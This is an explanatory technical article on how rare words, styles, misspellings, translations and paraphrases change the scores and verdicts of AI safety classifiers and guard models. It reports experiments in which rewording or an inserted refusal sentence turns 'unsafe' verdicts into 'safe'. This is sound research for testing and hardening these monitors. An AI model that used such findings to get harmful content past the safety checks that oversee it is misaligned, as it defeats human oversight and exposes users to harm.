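# Unusual wording and the confidence of AI safety classifiers

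## What a safety classifier measures and what counts as unusual wording

A safety classifier is a learned model that scores a text as safe or unsafe under a policy, which is a set of written rules about what an AI system should not say or help with. Companies use these classifiers to check what users ask their language models and what the models reply. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, which can't cover every way of phrasing something. A request rewritten in rare words, an old-fashioned style, a dialect or another language keeps its meaning and should get the same label, but its score may rise or fall, though in some classifiers it hardly changes.

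Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such an arrangement in a widely available model. Small classifiers monitor the requests sent to Fable 5 and the text it produces. When one flags a biology query, the system sends the query to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The first version blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. When the model came out, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average across all topics. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, call safety moderation a standard component of deployed language-model systems. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reconstructed* that researchers also use these classifiers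 as measuring instruments. Researchers often use a classifier's output to decide whether an attack on a language model succeeded, so its mistakes about wording can also affect research results.

### From a text to a score

Many current safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained further on labelled conversations. A guard model takes the text itself as input, whereas a probe takes a language model's internal activations. The guard of Singh and colleagues accepts up to three components, which a template joins into one sequence: the user's input (text, with an image if there is one), the assistant's reply, and a free-text policy. It returns a label, SAFE or UNSAFE, and on request adds the violated categories or a short chain of reasoning. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt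 classification, in which the guard classifies the user's request alone, from response classification, in which it classifies the reply in the context of the request.

Inside the model the label begins as a pair of numbers. A tokenizer cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From these the model computes a logit for every item in the vocabulary, an unbounded number that is higher for items more likely to come next. The guard's score uses only two of these logits, those of the label words. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, a platform for running such filters, give the formula, a softmax over the pair:

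$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Dividing numerator and denominator by the numerator gives

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = \sigma(d), \qquad d = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$$

where σ is the sigmoid function. *PSRT* (2025) makes the same step for the probability of "safe" and draws the consequence that the probability depends only on the margin between the two logits. If a rewording raises both by the same amount, the score stays put. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for checking the tool calls of AI agents, leaves out the sigmoid and works with the difference itself. After a correction for the model's standing bias towards one label, it rejects any call with a difference above 0. It also checks at start-up that each label word is a single token, since a word in two pieces has no single logit.

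The formula ignores how much probability the model gives to words other than "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" 95% of its probability over the whole vocabulary and "safe" 5%, the score is 0.95. If it gives them 1.9% and 0.1% and spreads the other 98% over words that aren't verdicts, the score is still 0.95. In principle, an odd text that makes the model depart from its answer format can therefore get the same score as a clear case.

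The system flags a text if its unsafe score is at or above a threshold. Wang and Li offer presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lower threshold catches more borderline cases but also raises more false alarms. The values below are calculated with the sigmoid function.

| Logit difference | Unsafe score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | unsafe | unsafe |
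| 1 | 0.73 | unsafe | safe |
| 0 | 0.50 | unsafe | safe |
| −1 | 0.27 | safe | safe |
| −3 | 0.05 | safe | safe |

If an unsafe request has a logit difference of 3 and a rewording of it has a difference of 1, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.73. A system with a threshold of 0.5 flags both versions, while one with a threshold of 0.9 flags only the original. The size of the fall in the score also depends on where it starts. If the logit difference falls from 8 to 6, which is also a drop of two points, the score only falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975. This second rewording would appear to have almost no effect in a study that reports scores, but the same effect as the first in a study that reports logit differences.

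### Lower scores, lower confidence and flips

Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to whichever label it returns, so it does not always move with the unsafe score. With a threshold of 0.5, both fall when an unsafe request goes from a difference of 3 to 1. When a harmless text goes from −3 to −1, the unsafe score rises from 0.05 to 0.27, while confidence in "safe" drops from 0.95 to 0.73. If a rewording takes an unsafe request from 3 to −3, the verdict flips to "safe" but confidence is 0.95 both before and after, so an operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would miss the error.

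*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla, sets separate thresholds for the unsafe score and for uncertainty, which is 1 minus the highest probability given to any label. It refuses a prompt if the unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it marks the prompt for review if the uncertainty is at least 0.45 and allows it if not.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of two refusals that a guard classified differently. The guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a 0.98 probability of being safe, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a probability of 0.41. The unsafe scores are therefore 0.02 and 0.59, a rise of about 4.3 in the logit difference. Neither sentence could harm anyone, though they may not mean quite the same thing, since only the second describes the conversation as unsafe.

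Studies count flips in different ways, so their figures need care to compare. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, compare each text with one rewording at a time and report the share of verdicts that change. Pinneri and Louizos compare each text with a set of paraphrases and count it as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the label. If each of fifteen paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, the second method would count 54% of texts as flipped.

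Some guards produce their scores differently. Wang and Li, who offer a rival product, argue that Qwen3Guard's first token carries no usable probability because the guard writes out a line of structured text. That seems right, but the label word comes a little later in the line and has its own logits. Lek and colleagues did compute a calibration error for Qwen3Guard, which requires a probability. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that learns to label every token of a reply, with 0 before the harmful content starts and 1 from there on, so it outputs a running series of scores. The guard that Lek and colleagues built hides the text being judged and estimates how probable that text would be under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe". The difference between the two log-probabilities then goes through the same sigmoid.

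### A change of wording as a distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a classifier learned from and the texts it is used on. The survey *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses the term covariate shift for the case where p(x), the frequency of a text x, differs between training and testing while p(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for x, stays the same. Unusual wording is one kind of covariate shift, because the correct label depends only on a text's meaning. A rewording therefore has the same correct label as the original, though it may be far less frequent in the training data.

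The changes that affect a classifier in use are rarely this clean. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes covariate shift alongside label shift, in which the proportions of the labels change, and concept shift, in which the correct labels for the same texts change. A week with more attacks than usual is roughly a label shift. Anthropic's August update involved something like a concept shift, because the company rewrote the rules on which biology questions should trigger the classifier. Such a shift can change the average score or the error rate even if nobody changes their wording.

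Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a monitor can detect a shift from the classifier's scores alone. The shifted texts were mostly harmful prompts and the reference texts were benign, so the paper acknowledges that an alarm might reflect the change in content as much as the change in wording. The paper also explains that operators may miss a real drop in accuracy, such as from 95% to 80%, because there is no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, which can take days or weeks.

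Paired texts avoid this difficulty. Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied guards that approve or block the actions of AI agents. In 1,220 labelled steps, they reworded or translated only the user's instruction and kept the agent's history, proposed action and correct label identical to the byte. They also included a placebo edit that added a trailing space and collapsed double spaces. This edit doesn't change the meaning but can change the tokens, so any guard decisions it flips are noise. Subtracting the placebo's flip rate from the flip rate of a real rewording gives an estimate of the wording's effect.

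These comparisons assume that the rewrite keeps the original meaning. If the meaning changes, the classifier may be right to change its label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had two language models judge every rewrite, and a person read all 580 rewrites in the preregistered part of the study. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to filter their automatic paraphrases. Its precision was over 90% on a standard test of sentence similarity. If that precision carries over to their paraphrases, up to one in ten of those it accepted could still have a changed meaning. Flip rates from automatic paraphrases are therefore better read as upper estimates of the effect of wording on those texts.

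### Kinds of unusual wording

Rare words are the easiest to measure. *SUBTLEX-UK* (2014), a frequency list drawn from 201.7 million words of British television subtitles, introduced a scale for the purpose:

$$\text{Zipf value} = \log_{10}(\text{occurrences per billion words})$$

A word with a Zipf value of 3 occurs about once per million words. Each point is a tenfold difference, so a word with a value of 4 occurs about ten times per million words and a word with a value of 2 about once per ten million. The scale runs from about 1 to 7, and its makers put the border between low and high frequency somewhere between 3 and 4. About 80% of the distinct words in the subtitles have values below 3.

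*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) assembled 429 rare English words, including "pusillanimous", "gasconade" and "recondite". Their median Zipf value is 2.34. Its comparison set of everyday words has a median of 4.97, so the typical common word is about 430 times as frequent as the typical rare one.

A guard may see a rare word only once or twice in its labelled training data. Lek and colleagues trained their guard on 40,000 labelled examples. If the examples averaged a hundred words each (a round figure, for illustration), the set would hold 4 million words, and a word with a Zipf value of 2.34 would appear about once. Developers first train the underlying language model on vastly more text, so a guard can have plenty of evidence about what a rare word means and almost none about how it bears on the label. Published Zipf values do not capture this gap, because they come from general collections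 of text and not from any guard's training set.

A text can also be improbable without containing rare words. "The ladder apologised to the soup" consists of everyday words, so their Zipf values don't show that the sentence is odd. Its probability under a language model does, because it is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) connected the two measures using generated pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, with content words from three bands of Zipf values: 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2 and 1.2 to 2.2. As the words became rarer, sentence probability fell steadily in every base model tested, but the models' accuracy at telling the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the top band and the bottom. A guard may do worse, since it judges safety rather than grammar,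 but the result is a reason not to assume that a model must misjudge a text merely because it assigns the text a low probability.

Style is harder to measure. Pinneri and Louizos had replies rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, in legalese, in an overly dramatic voice and in pirate talk. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used styles closer to what users type: terse, casual, or wordy and polite. A new style changes vocabulary, syntax and length at once, so when style has an effect, we can't tell which of these caused it.

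Misspelling makes wording unusual at the level of letters. Demirkiran and Ernstberger imitated typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard in 8% of the eligible words. Such an error turns a common word into a string with a frequency near zero. A human reader easily recognizes the intended word, but the tokenizer receives only the misspelled string and usually splits it into different tokens from those of the correct spelling.

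Dialects and other languages are unusual only relative to the classifier's training. A request in Swahili may consist entirely of everyday Swahili words, with high Zipf values in any Swahili frequency list, and still be unlike almost everything a guard has learned from. Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose their five languages by how much data exists in each. German and French have the most, Turkish has less, and Swahili and Amharic have much less than Turkish. Words can also differ in meaning between varieties of one language. *SUBTLEX-UK* gives "biscuits" and "pants" as examples from British and American English. The same string can therefore need a different reading, and possibly a different label, depending on who wrote it.

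### Errors and calibration

Recall is the share of unsafe texts that a classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags. A classifier that flagged 317 of the 352 unsafe steps and 87 of the 868 safe steps in Demirkiran and Ernstberger would have a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Wording that lowers the scores of unsafe texts can reduce recall, and wording that raises the scores of safe texts can increase false positives. Wording that lowers the scores of both causes more misses but fewer false positives, and if these changes roughly cancel out, accuracy over all texts hardly changes.

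When unsafe texts are rare, most flags can be false positives even if the false-positive rate is low. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 will place about eleven of every twelve flags on harmless requests. At these rates, a dialect or style that doubled the false-positive rate for its users would nearly double the number of flags they receive.

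Neither rate shows whether the probabilities themselves deserve trust. For that the usual property is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are correct. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated classifier gets 80% right. Liu and colleagues, who found that guard models tend to be overconfident, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N verdicts into M groups by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

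$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the m-th group, acc is its share of correct verdicts, and conf is its mean confidence. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. Eighty have a confidence of 0.95, and 80% of those are correct, so the gap is 0.15. The other twenty have a confidence of 0.65, and 60% of those are correct, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13.

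A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. On a test set that is half safe and half unsafe, a guard that guesses at random and always reports a confidence of 0.5 has an expected error of zero by this measure. The bigger problem for unusual wording is that ECE is an average, so it can hide large errors on a small group of texts. Suppose a guard always reports a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time on ordinary texts, but only 45% of the time on the 2% of texts in an unfamiliar style. Its confidence on those texts is 0.5 too high, yet the ECE for the whole set is only 0.01.

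## How a rare word changes the score

Someone who writes "recondite" instead of "obscure" means the same thing but gives a guard model a different input. The tokenizer will probably split the rarer word into more pieces. The word also appeared far less often in the training data of the guard's underlying language model, and it may not appear at all in the guard's labelled safety examples. Any of these differences could change the unsafe score. The evidence for such effects is fairly strong for small models, mixed for large ones, and mostly indirect for guards.

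### Splitting into tokens

Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from frequency counts. Common strings get their own token, and the tokenizer splits everything else into smaller parts. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a word needed roughly 10,000 occurrences in the training text to get its own token, as Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky explain in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021). "Intermission" occurred less often, so BERT's tokenizer splits it into "inter" and "mission". It splits "bleach" into "b", "lea" and "ch".

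When BERT splits a word into tokens, the vector of the first token usually still identifies the word, even though a token such as "inter" begins "intermission", "interwar" and "interwoven". Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell which of a thousand words a BERT vector came from, using only the first token's vector for split words. The classifiers misidentified 4% of the split words and 17% of the whole ones. BERT's layers mix information between neighbouring tokens, so "inter" before "mission" gets a different vector from "inter" before "war". The classifiers probably did worse on whole words because those words are common, and common words tend to have many senses. The error rate was 40% for words with more than 10 million occurrences and 3% for words with 100 to 1,000.

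That result is dated, and it shows only that a rare word has a recognisable vector. A model could give "recondite" a distinct vector and still not place it near "obscure". *Saying, Not Knowing* tested meaning directly by asking small and medium-sized models to define rare words before and after compression, which stores each weight in fewer bits. If splitting rare words into pieces were the problem, models with larger vocabularies should have lost fewer definitions, because they keep more rare words whole. But vocabulary size had almost no relation to how many definitions a model lost (a rank correlation of 0.12), while the number of parameters had a strong one (0.72). Two Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer, yet at the heaviest compression the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 67% of its correct definitions and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 4%.

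Compression damaged knowledge of rare words more than common ones in all eight models below 2 billion parameters, and the difference was statistically significant in six. One compressed model still wrote fluent sentences with "dirge" in them, but when asked for a definition it replied that "dirge" was not a recognised English word. None of these models was a guard, but some guards are that small. Qwen3Guard comes in a version with 0.6 billion parameters and Llama Guard 3 in one with 1 billion. If an operator compresses such a guard heavily to save memory, it could lose its knowledge of rare words first, and a test set of ordinary prompts might not reveal the loss. However, a common form of 4-bit compression did no measurable damage to models of 1 billion parameters or more.

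### What training does to a rare token's vector

Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that the model adjusts during training. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, worked out where the adjustments come from when a model learns to predict the next token. The model compares a vector h for the context with the embedding w of each token and turns the results into probabilities. For a rare token r, the gradient of the training loss is, in simplified form,

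$$\nabla_{w_r} L = \sum_{i:\, y_i = r} (p_{r|i} - 1)\,h_i \;+\; \sum_{j:\, y_j \neq r} p_{r|j}\,h_j$$

where y is the correct next token and p is the probability the model gives to r in that context. Training moves the embedding against the gradient. The first sum therefore pulls it towards contexts in which r is the right answer, and the second pushes it away from all the others. A rare token gets few pulls and a great many small pushes, so its position comes to depend more on where it does not belong than on what it means. In a six-layer model, Yu and colleagues switched off the pushes from contexts whose right answer was a common token. The model's perplexity on rare tokens, which is lower when it gives them more probability, fell to about a tenth.

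The effect of word frequency is less uniform in newer models. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed embeddings through the later stages of training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of English-dominant models, rare tokens kept moving more than common ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and a token's average distance from its mean position. In EuroBERT, a multilingual family, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's balanced mix of languages and its different training task, filling in masked words, weaken the effect of frequency.

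This and Zhou and colleagues' finding that the vectors of rare words vary less than those of common words can both be true, because the studies measured different kinds of variation. Zhou and colleagues compared one word's vectors across different sentences in a finished model, while Bernas and colleagues compared one token's embedding across stages of training. A rare word's embedding could shift during training, and the word could still get nearly the same vector in every sentence afterwards.

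Researchers disagree about whether the geometry of the embedding space matters. In many language models, token vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions. This is called anisotropy, and Yu and colleagues traced it to rare tokens. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) reviews studies in which reducing the crowding improved results and others in which it did not, or in which more crowding helped. Bernas and colleagues cite work that attributes this to the attention mechanism, and they think the crowding may even help models generalise. The evidence is too mixed to justify predicting a guard's errors from the shape of its embedding space.

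### A classifier that counts words

The labelled safety data are easier to reason about, because a much simpler classifier shows what happens when they run short. Suppose a classifier counts how often each word occurs in unsafe and in safe training texts, and suppose the two classes contain the same number of texts and of words. Each word in a new text then adds this amount to the logit difference d:

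$$\Delta d(w) = \ln \frac{n_{\text{unsafe}}(w) + 1}{n_{\text{safe}}(w) + 1}$$

Adding one to each count, a standard correction called add-one smoothing, prevents a word with a count of zero from producing an infinite score. A word that occurs 180 times in unsafe texts and 20 times in safe ones adds ln(181/21), or 2.15, to d. If the other words add a total of 0.5, d is 2.65 and the unsafe score is 0.93. The table shows what happens if a writer replaces only that word with a synonym.

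| Occurrences in unsafe texts | Occurrences in safe texts | Added to the logit difference | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 2.15 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.45 |

The score changes partly because evidence is lost. A synonym that never occurred in training contributes nothing, so the score depends only on the other words, which here give 0.62. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag the text, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would not. A rare word can cause a false alarm as well as a miss, depending on the word it replaces. If the original word had been typical of safe texts, with 20 unsafe occurrences and 180 safe ones, replacing it would have raised the score from 0.16 to 0.62.

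A single occurrence of the synonym restores only a little of the evidence. Suppose that, like the common word, the synonym has a nine-in-ten chance of occurring in an unsafe text rather than a safe one. Its single occurrence then adds an average of 0.55 to the logit difference, about a quarter of what the common word added.

The rest of the change is noise. The synonym in the last row occurred only once, by chance in a safe text, and that is enough to take the score below 0.5. Such accidents are common when the vocabulary is large. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, point out that many words in a finite dataset will correlate with a label by chance, and they found both neural networks and simple word-count models vulnerable to substitutions. Among 1,000 words that have no real tendency either way and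 occur three times each, in separate texts, about 250 will have all three occurrences in the same class. Each of those will add or subtract 1.39 by chance.

Noise can also build up over a text. Nine words with one chance occurrence each give a total with a standard deviation of about 2.1, nearly as much as the strongest word in the table contributes. These errors average out across many texts, so a study that reports only the average change in score could miss them, even if many verdicts flipped in each direction.

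The size of the noise depends on the smoothing. If the classifier added 0.01 to each count instead of 1, a single unsafe occurrence would add 4.6 to the logit difference, more than twice what the word with 200 occurrences adds in the table.

### Where a language model departs from the count

The counting classifier treats "recondite" and "obscure" as unrelated strings. A language model usually learns from its general training text that they mean similar things, so safety examples containing one can affect the score of the other. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found a similar pattern in the chat model Qwen3.5-4B. They appended each of 71,583 words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, and measured how far each word moved the model's internal state along a direction associated with refusal. A simple regression on the words' input embeddings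 predicted the size of the movement with a correlation of 0.78. A word's effect therefore follows largely from its representation and doesn't require a separate count for that word. However, their list drew mainly on the 50,000 most frequent English words, so the result is weaker evidence about the rarest ones.

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that how well a model learns a word depends on more than how often the word appears in training. The study tested small language models, of around 150 million parameters each, on sentences in which a word either fitted or had been swapped with another of similar frequency. In the test of meaning, accuracy was about 32 percentage points lower for rare words than for frequent ones in models trained on 10 million words of text, and about 29 points lower in models trained on 100 million. But when a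 word appeared equally often in both collections, the models trained on the larger one learned it better on average. The additional text contained no more examples of that word, so it must have helped by teaching the models more about the language around it.

A language model also processes words together, whereas the count adds them up one at a time. The surrounding sentence often shows what an unfamiliar word means. When Algayres and colleagues gave the models example text at test time, without further training, almost all of them scored higher on meaning.

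For these reasons, lost evidence and noise should both be smaller in a large guard than in the table, though probably not zero. When the counting classifier lacks evidence about a word, that word's contribution shrinks to nothing, so a text full of unknown words gets a score near 0.5. The analogy also fails here, because an unfamiliar word can push a guard model's two logits further apart, and the guard may then give a wrong verdict with high confidence.

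### Improbable sentences and uncertain labels

It is tempting to think that a guard must be unsure about any text that a language model finds improbable. Bayes' rule shows why that does not follow:

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid x)}{p(\text{safe} \mid x)} = \ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{unsafe})}{p(x \mid \text{safe})} + \ln \frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})}$$

If a rare word makes the text x a thousand times less probable among both unsafe and safe texts, the two factors cancel and the label is as certain as before. A sentence can therefore be very improbable and still obviously harmless, such as "The ladder apologised to the soup."

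White and Arase's test, built from pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, shows this cancelling. From the most frequent words to the rarest, the log probability of the grammatical sentences fell by an average of 2.58 per word. In natural logarithms, that makes each word about 13 times less probable and a ten-word sentence more than a hundred billion times less probable. The ungrammatical sentences became less probable by a similar amount, so accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Odd combinations of words also did little harm, even though 86% of the grammatically linked word pairs that White and Arase extracted from the rarest band never occurred in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18% in the most frequent band. Accuracy still declined when they compared sentences with the same number of tokens, so splitting words into tokens does not explain the decline.

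Rare words lowered accuracy much more than average when the answer depended on knowing a particular word. A model can judge "these dealerships" against "this dealerships" from the endings alone, but it can only reject "Splicers weren't flounced" if it has learned that "flounce" takes no object. Accuracy fell by 15 points on one set of passive sentences and by 18 on a set of reflexives that required knowing the gender of rare nouns. Accuracy rose on a few constructions, and White and Arase think this is because rare words sometimes removed misleading associations that the common words had brought in.

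Those two losses come from a version of the test that more closely resembles a guard. White and Arase asked each model whether a sentence was acceptable and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no", just as a guard's unsafe score is calculated from two label logits. Overall, nine of the ten models lost between 1.2 and 4.5 points. The tenth lost 7, but its accuracy was close to chance throughout.

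Some of the decline came from the test sentences themselves. Three native speakers judged a sample of the pairs. On constructions where the models had declined, the share of pairs the speakers could not decide on rose from 16% with common words to 33% with the rarest, and they often said this was because they did not know the words. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended, the models' decline on those constructions shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

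Smaller models depend much more on word frequency. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* compared sentence pairs in which the grammatical sentence had the more frequent words with pairs in which it had the less frequent ones. The accuracy of standard models trained on about 10 million tokens differed by up to 13.7 points between the two groups. This is a harder test than White and Arase's because the frequencies differ within a pair and do not cancel out.

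In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in big models. They propose a "Textual Frequency Law", which says that a model does better with the more frequent of two phrasings that have the same meaning. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each question ten times in more common words and ten times in less common words, and selected the most and least frequent versions by the geometric mean of their word frequencies. They kept only the pairs that all three human annotators accepted as equivalent. On school mathematics problems, the common versions raised accuracy by about 8 points in each of three models, for example from 63.6% to 71.5% in DeepSeek-V3. On commonsense questions, the gain was only about 2 points.

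Frequency may not fully explain the difference. The instruction for the less common versions was to use "less common, more complex words", and the resulting mathematics problems were about two school grades harder to read by a standard formula. Lu and colleagues respond that complexity and frequency correlate only weakly in their data. In translation, the common versions also kept their advantage when both sentences had equally deep grammatical structure, but that comparison doesn't control for the difficulty of the words.

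The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. A mathematics problem takes several steps, and misreading one word can cause an error in any of them. A commonsense question takes fewer steps, and the 2-point loss on these questions is close to what White and Arase found. A guard that returns a label immediately is probably more like the second case, unless its verdict depends on the one word it has not learned.

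### Surface cues

A classifier's verdict sometimes depends on one word or phrase for reasons other than its meaning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how a model that finds a predictive feature in its training data may come to rely on it entirely, even if the feature is an accident of how the data was collected. Safety datasets contain many such features. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives the examples "vulnerability" and "exploit", which are frequent in safety datasets but also appear in ordinary requests. It suggests, as an intuition about training reasoning models, that they learn simple cues like these first, and that once the cues have reduced the error, there is little pressure to learn what makes a request harmful.

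Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced one cue, refusal language, from the training data of guard models to their verdicts. Developers often collect safe replies from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful replies from models that don't. As a result, the replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, included 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard model could do very well on such data by learning that refusal language means a reply is safe.

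Feng and colleagues took replies that people had labelled harmful and inserted a short refusal sentence, changing nothing else. They counted a failure if at least one of three refusal sentences changed a guard's verdict from "harmful" to "unharmful". They also inserted three control sentences without a refusal to measure how often any added sentence would do the same. Guards trained on the two datasets above had failure rates of 16% to 38% on the main test, compared with 1% to 6% for the controls. Two guards whose training data included a wider variety of safe replies failed in about 5% of cases, hardly more often than with the controls. In the three families that came in two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average.

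The cue seems to affect the safety verdict partly independently of whether the guard detects a refusal. Five of the guards also classify whether a reply is a refusal. When a refusal sentence flipped the safety verdict, the refusal label changed too in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. In seven guards, Feng and colleagues then searched for the internal components that carried the cue's influence and switched them off, without retraining anything else. This removed 0.7% to 8.6% of the components. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on one benchmark and from 20.4% to 4.1% on another. The guards stayed about as good at recognising harmful replies and real refusals, so they must have had other, sounder evidence to use.

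Single words in a request can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that chat models refused and replaced the word that seemed to cause each refusal with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate dropped by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that had no influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. The study tested whether chat models would answer, not how guards would label the prompts, but it shows that replacing a word can have little effect on a model, depending on which word is replaced.

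### Rarity or a lost cue

This makes the effect of rare words hard to measure. Replacing a common word with a rare one lowers the word's frequency and may also remove a cue. With the counting classifier, the results of these two changes can look alike. In every row below, the other words still add 0.5.

| Replacement | Counts before (unsafe/safe) | Counts after (unsafe/safe) | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|
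| Cue word by an unknown rare word | 180/20 | 0/0 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Cue word by a common word that is not a cue | 180/20 | 100/100 | 0.93 → 0.62 |
| Common word that is not a cue by an unknown rare word | 100/100 | 0/0 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Cue word by a rare word with the same tendency | 180/20 | 9/1 | 0.93 → 0.89 |

The first two replacements lower the score by the same amount, although the second involves no rare word. The third introduces a rare word but does not change the score. Researchers who tested only the first kind of replacement would find a large drop and could easily attribute it to rarity. The score falls by only 0.04 in the last row, which comes closest to isolating the effect of rarity because the new word supports the same label as the old one but appears in fewer training examples.

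If the rare synonym is also vaguer, a lower score may be partly correct. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that a changed score is evidence of reliance on a shortcut only if the edit preserves the information relevant to safety. Harmless prompts like those of Zhang and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because the right verdict is the same before and after the edit.

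No experiment published since the start of 2025 appears to vary word frequency alone on a guard model. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they chose synonyms that had no association with harm and did not control for how common the words were. A proper test would compare rare and common synonyms that are equally explicit, so that neither carries a cue the other lacks. It would replace influential and uninfluential words separately, and report logit differences as well as flipped classifications, because a large change in the logit can barely move a score near 1. We therefore don't know how large the effect of frequency alone is, even though some defences already replace rare words with common ones before the text reaches the classifier. I would guess from the grammar results that the average effect is small, with occasional large errors on words the guard has barely learned.

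## How far rewording moves the verdicts of guard models

No experiment has isolated word frequency in a guard model, but several have reworded whole texts and counted how many verdicts changed. Two of them seem to contradict each other. Pinneri and Louizos found that when a guard had confidently called a reply unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that rewording a user's instruction in English hardly changed the verdicts of general-purpose models. Averaged over six rewordings, it changed at most 1.4 percentage points more of any such model's verdicts than changing only the spacing did. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the researchers reworded and how they counted, and some from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

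### Paraphrased replies

Pinneri and Louizos tested two sizes of each of three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, and used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write replies. The same model then paraphrased each reply and discarded paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning.

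Each guard gave every reply and every paraphrase a probability of being safe, which is 1 minus the unsafe score. Pinneri and Louizos called an original reply confidently unsafe if this probability was at most 0.25, confidently safe if it was at least 0.75, and ambiguous otherwise. They then repeated the test with replies rewritten in four styles: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. The table gives the percentage of replies in each band for which at least one rewording moved the probability across 0.5.

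| Guard | Unsafe, ordinary paraphrases | Ambiguous, ordinary | Safe, ordinary | Unsafe, four styles | Ambiguous, four styles | Safe, four styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 83 | 0.25 | 58 | 84 | 6.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75 | 77 | 0.80 | 85 | 91 | 13.3 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60 | 24 | 0.06 | 20 | 69 | 18.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36 | 49 | 0.77 | 27 | 88 | 49.4 |
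| ShieldGemma 9B | 39 | 50 | 0.58 | 42 | 84 | 9.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53 | 51 | 0.49 | 55 | 91 | 11.5 |

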